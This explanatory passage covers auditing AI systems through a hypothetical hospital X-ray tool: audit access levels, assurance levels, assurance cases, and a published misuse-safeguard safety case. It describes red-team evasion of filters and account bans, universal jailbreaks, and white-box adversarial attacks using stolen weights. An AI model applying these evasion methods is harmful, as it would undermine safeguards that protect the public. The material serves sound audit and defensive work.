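Suppose the hospital adds the missing threshold to its contract, requiring the tool to flag at least 90% of diseased cases and at most 15% of healthy ones under random noise of 5 grey levels. An auditor has the company's records and can run her own tests, and she has to combine the two in a report that a hospital manager can use. The conclusions she can draw depend first on what the company lets her see.

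### What each kind of access supports

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to the system from access to information about how the company built and uses it.

| Access | What the auditor can do with the X-ray tool | Robustness conclusions it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: she sends inputs and reads outputs | Run noisy X-rays; look for damaging changes by trial and error | A minimum detection rate at the stated noise level; particular failures under attack |
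| Grey-box: she also sees some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer | Notice when a change moves the tool towards a wrong answer, and search in that direction | Often a tighter upper limit on performance under attack |
| White-box: she has the whole model, including its weights | Calculate which changes do most damage; give the network to a solver | A tighter limit still, or a proof covering a defined set of changes |
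| Outside-the-box: she sees code, documents, training data and internal results | Check how the team tested, and on which images it trained | Whether the team followed its procedure, and how far to trust a test result |

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee a system's behaviour without further assumptions. For the noise claim, the main assumption is that the X-rays are a random draw from the cases the claim covers, which the auditor can arrange herself. Black-box access therefore gives her most of what she needs to check the claim. She cannot find out by querying the tool whether the company trained it on the same X-rays, so she also needs to see the training records.

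*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. With documents alone, the auditor would have to take the detection rate on trust.

An attacker looking for the most damaging change to an image wants to know how the disease score responds to each pixel. With the weights, a computer can calculate this for every pixel at once. Without them, the simplest method is to change one pixel at a time slightly and query the tool after each change, which takes 50,176 queries for a 224 × 224 image just to work out the first step of the attack. More sophisticated methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as inefficient versions of the white-box calculation. They argue that auditors should have white-box access even if the public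 will only ever get black-box access, because white-box access is better for finding problems.

While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs (quoted by Casper and colleagues). This is a fair point about the noise claim, because test results on 300 noisy X-rays are better evidence than any amount of code. But it doesn't justify withholding the weights from an auditor who has to assess attacks.

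Some practical evidence supports deeper access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic gave American and British government testers prototypes of its safeguards and several versions of its system, including completely unprotected ones, and that deeper access let them make more sophisticated discoveries. This is the developer's own account, not a controlled comparison.

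A company may still worry that the auditor will leak its model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting her run white-box methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or having her work at the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. She could also develop her tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into sensitive nuclear facilities.

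### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors with the same access may still differ in how thoroughly they investigate. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The X-ray company does not develop such systems, but the underlying questions apply to it too.

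| Level | Duration | Access | Typical methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on and off; limited internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs, incident records, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Rerunning some internal tests, extensive red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
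| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as managers make them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; facilities at short notice | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

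The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are uncertain and depend on significant investment starting soon. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

An AAL describes the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, she relies heavily on what the company tells her, so her conclusion should be modest, such as "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, she bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathered herself, which should catch sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. She can expect to catch most deliberate concealment only from AAL-3 upward, and AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded attempt to deceive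 her.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for three connected reasons. First, the auditor would need to know that nobody had left out anything important, and it is very hard to prove that no employee switched off a safety feature or carried out a model's weights on a USB stick. Second, she would need to keep this knowledge up to date, because such changes can happen almost instantly. Third, the information that would convince her is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptography might eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model, but existing methods are too demanding for practical use at scale. Trials of secure joint testing have so far used only small models that were not in commercial use.

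The hospital needs far less than AAL-4 to learn whether the tool copes with scanner noise. If the auditor designs and runs the test herself, the company has few opportunities to mislead her. The company's honesty matters more for questions she cannot test directly, such as how many failed runs preceded the successful one.

### When a correct finding about one part misleads

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give the hospital a false belief. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, treating a part as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

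The first, "portfolio blindness", occurs when the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume that the rest are similar. The X-ray company adjusts its tool for particular hospitals' scanners, so a good result for the standard version may not apply to the adjusted version this hospital will receive. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic, for example, lets some vetted users work with models without its misuse filters restricting the output, so a test of the filtered version would miss some of what is in use.

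"Configuration drift" means the system around the model changes while the model stays the same. Suppose the X-ray tool gives each image a disease score between 0 and 1 and flags anything above 0.30. In the audit it flags 285 of 300 diseased cases. A month later, radiologists complain about false alarms, and an engineer raises the cut-off to 0.40 by editing one line in a settings file. If 18 of the 285 cases had scored between 0.30 and 0.40, the tool would now flag only 267 of the 300, or 89%.

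Nobody has retrained the network, the product is still called version 4.2, and the audit report was accurate when the auditor signed it. If she checked only the network file in the hospital against the one she tested, the two would match even if other files that affect the result had changed. She should therefore record a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if the contents do) for every file that affects the result, including the settings and the image compression software.

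Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. Suppose the company adds a program that smooths noise out of X-rays before the network analyzes them. The program might pass its own test because the images look cleaner, and the network might pass its test on unsmoothed images. But if smoothing also removes faint nodules, the two together could miss cases that the network would have caught alone.

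The last error is a mismatch of security boundaries, where a company guards its public interface well but leaves its internal systems exposed. This also affects robustness, because a thief who copied the X-ray network could work out damaging changes at leisure with white-box methods, then use them on the hospital's copy. An auditor who had assumed that attackers had only black-box access would have tested against the wrong threat model.

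Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole. That makes sense for a developer with dozens of models and a risk of catastrophic misuse. The hospital is buying one product, so a narrower audit is enough if the report names the exact configuration and doesn't suggest that it covers anything else.

### Rerunning the company's own tests

At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's internal tests to check that it ran them as described. This connects the records to the test evidence, because auditors can check whether the system behaves as recorded, which they can't establish from the logs alone.

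Suppose the X-ray company has logged 40 noise tests on various versions of its model over the past year. The auditor chooses eight at random and asks for the model, the settings, the images and the random numbers that generated the noise in each. She reruns the tests on her own computer. Her detection rates should match the log almost exactly, though an occasional image with a score very close to the cut-off may be classified differently because her chip rounds numbers differently.

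If all eight match, she has good reason to trust the log in general, though less reason to trust any single entry. Eight reruns would expose at least one false entry about 92% of the time if ten of the 40 were false, but only about 36% if two were. If the company can't produce the files for one of the tests, she should report that too, because it is evidence about the company's record-keeping.

A matching rerun on the company's images confirms that the company reported its result honestly, but not that the test was good, because badly chosen images would produce the same inflated score again. The auditor therefore also needs new X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the tool scored 95% on the company's images and 84% on hers, the gap would cast doubt on the company's claim even though its log was accurate.

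### An assurance case for the X-ray claim

An assurance case shows readers how the auditor's logs, reruns, fingerprints, interviews and detection rate fit together. It states a main claim, smaller claims that would jointly establish it, and the evidence for each. When the main claim is that a system is safe, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which limits the argument to a given application in a given environment.

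The top claim for the X-ray tool is that version 4.2 meets both limits in the contract when images contain the stated noise. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The company kept the test images apart from development | An inventory of the training data, access logs for the test archive, a comparison of patient numbers | A test patient turns up in the training data |
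| B. The tool meets both limits on the test images | It flags 285 of 300 diseased cases and 30 of 300 healthy ones | A lower limit under 90% for diseased cases, or an upper limit over 15% for healthy ones |
| C. The test noise resembles real scanner noise | Measurements by hospital physicists | Real noise is much stronger in some parts of the image |
| D. Hospitals receive the system that the auditor tested | Matching fingerprints for the network, the settings and the image-processing software | A hospital's copy uses a different cut-off |

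If A is true, the tool cannot have memorised the test images, so the rates in B should hold for new images from the same hospitals. C extends the result from simulated noise to scanner noise, and D extends it from the auditor's computer to the hospital. The results in B imply, with 95% confidence for each bound, that the tool flags at least 92.4% of diseased cases and at most about 13% of healthy ones, so it satisfies both limits.

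A rests mainly on process evidence and B on direct evidence, and neither is much use without the other. Suppose an auditor finds from the access logs that 100 of the 300 diseased test images were in the training data. The tool flagged all 100 of those and 185 of the other 200. Its overall score is still 95%, but the lower limit for the other 200 is about 88.7%, so the test no longer supports the claim. An auditor who had checked only the score would have passed the tool, and one who had checked only the records would have found the problem without knowing whether it mattered.

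A written case also shows what nobody has checked. This one contains no claim about tilted patients or dark images, for example, so a reader can see that the evidence does not cover them.

### Three model conclusions

The auditor should not merge her findings into a statement that the company has been "audited for robustness". She has three things to report, and a reader could need any one of them without the others. Her conclusions might read:

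1. **On the procedure.** "In our opinion, the company followed its written noise-testing procedure, in all material respects, in the year to 30 September 2026. We examined 60 release records chosen at random and the record for version 4.2, and we reran eight of the company's tests. This opinion concerns the company's conduct and not the performance of its tool."

2. **On the claim.** "The evidence supports the claim that version 4.2, in the configuration listed in the appendix, flags at least 90% of diseased cases and at most 15% of healthy ones when images carry random noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. It flagged 285 of 300 diseased cases and 30 of 300 healthy ones. This finding applies to hospitals similar to those that supplied the test images. It lapses on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, the cut-off or the image processing."

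3. **On deliberate manipulation.** "We did not test images that someone had altered to deceive the tool. We reach no conclusion on whether it would withstand them, and readers should not treat our finding on random noise as evidence that it would."

Evidence against one of the first two conclusions may not weaken the other. If the company had skipped its noise test on a dozen earlier releases, the auditor might have to qualify the first, but her own test of version 4.2 would still support the second.

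In the third, the auditor should avoid the "nothing has come to our attention" form, which would be true even if she never looked. She should also explain why she reached no conclusion. The hospital has no reason to be alarmed if the reason is that it did not ask about attacks, but it should know if the company refused to let her examine the network. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do.

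### A published safety case for misuse safeguards

Evidence is hardest to combine when it concerns deliberate manipulation, because a red team's failure to break a system doesn't translate directly into a failure rate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use such results. Its example is a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer relies on safeguards such as filters, account bans and training the model to refuse. The safety case's top claim is that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold.

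The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Red-teamers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each person takes to get each one. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned but lets them continue, since a real ban would interrupt the search. It then adds a separate team's estimate of the time they would have needed to get a new account. The result is E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

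A risk model then converts time into harm. For any version of the assistant, or for a world without it, the expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to persist, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The safeguards affect p(t) by slowing attackers down:

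p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

where Q is the number of requests a day that an attacker would make of an unprotected assistant. The developer compares R for the safeguarded assistant with R for no assistant at all, and the difference is the added risk.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day, which would take 20 days without safeguards. If the red team needed 40 days to get past the safeguards for 100 requests, the attacker now needs 60 days for the same chance of success. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty for 60, the safeguards stop nine in ten of those who would otherwise have persisted long enough, even though the red team eventually beat every filter.

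This use of red-team results is attractive because it doesn't assume that the safeguards are unbreakable, but the red team must be at least as good as the attackers, or E(r) will be too high. Clymer and colleagues treat the red team's ability as a separate claim and support it with process evidence: the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, gives them at least the resources an amateur would have, and makes sure they hold no shares in the company.

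The estimate could also suddenly become invalid if someone published a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request and that others can reuse without any extra effort. The developer therefore keeps the red team searching after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. The plan would not work for a harm that an attacker could cause in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

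The case is openly hypothetical and provides no evidence about any real assistant. At several points the only support listed is "expert assessment", including for whether the requests are representative and whether the risk model's assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Real developers do use safeguards of this kind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures meant to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm. An auditor examining such a developer could use the hypothetical case as a list of what to ask for, starting with the red team's times and the identity of the experts.

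### Who pays the auditor

If the X-ray company chooses and pays the auditor, she has a reason to please it. Paying her the same fee whatever she finds helps, but she may still hope for next year's contract. An AI developer that dislikes a report can also refuse the auditor access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

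They propose that lead auditors own no shares in the companies they examine, and that people who move between a developer and an auditing firm observe a cooling-off period. Auditing firms should also disclose their financial ties and avoid depending on any one client. Other industries often set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client, which may be too strict for a field with so few possible clients. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body could inspect the auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

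The more radical remedy is to have someone else pay. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or the customers who rely on the product. For instance, twenty hospitals could jointly choose an auditor for the X-ray tool and split the fee equally. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer might also welcome a pessimistic report that justified a higher premium, so its incentive to be accurate may depend on competition between insurers. There is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research instead of choosing one. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have both experience of the problem and an interest in the market for audits.

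### Arguments built to persuade

Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants it to succeed. The X-ray company could mislead the hospital with a case in which every statement is true. For example, if most of the tool's misses came from portable scanners, claims A to D would all still be true, because none of them refers to the type of scanner.

The auditor can protect herself by not starting from the company's argument. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to widen their enquiries if they find something unexpected. They also recommend writing down the questions, measures and standard for success before anyone sees the results, as scientists do when they register a study in advance. The X-ray auditor could commit beforehand to reporting detection rates for portable and fixed scanners separately, which would make an awkward result much harder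 to hide.

The auditor can also try to refute the case directly. The last column of the table above lists findings that would defeat each claim, because a claim that no finding could defeat adds nothing to the case. A colleague could spend a few days trying to produce each of those findings and looking for claims missing from the table. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues suggest recording its objections where appropriate, so that readers can see what it disputed and how the auditor responded.

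The process still requires judgement, and two competent auditors may disagree about whether simulated noise is realistic enough. Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors as one measure of audit quality that the field should track.

### Conclusions that expire with the next update

The X-ray company updates its tool every month, so an auditor who takes three months may report on a version that no hospital still uses. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

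One proposal is to check each thing about as often as it changes. An auditor might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, and a public register would flag or downgrade the finding when one of them no longer held. Deciding which changes count is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but nobody has agreed how much an AI system must change before it needs a new audit.

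The hospital could do some of the monitoring itself by having a computer run the same 50 noisy X-rays through the tool every night and compare the scores with those from the audit. Any difference would show that something had changed. If the computer also compared which images the tool flagged, it could detect a change to the cut-off that the company forgot to mention. The check could miss a change that affected only other kinds of image, and someone would have to repeat the full test to find out whether a change was for the better.

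The assurance case makes the audit easier to repeat because it shows which evidence an update affects. If the company has only moved the cut-off, the auditor can apply the new one to the scores she saved, recalculate B and check the settings again for D. If it has retrained the network, she must also return to A, since the new training data might include her test images, and run the tool again. If the hospital has bought a new kind of scanner, she needs new measurements for C, even though the tool hasn't changed.
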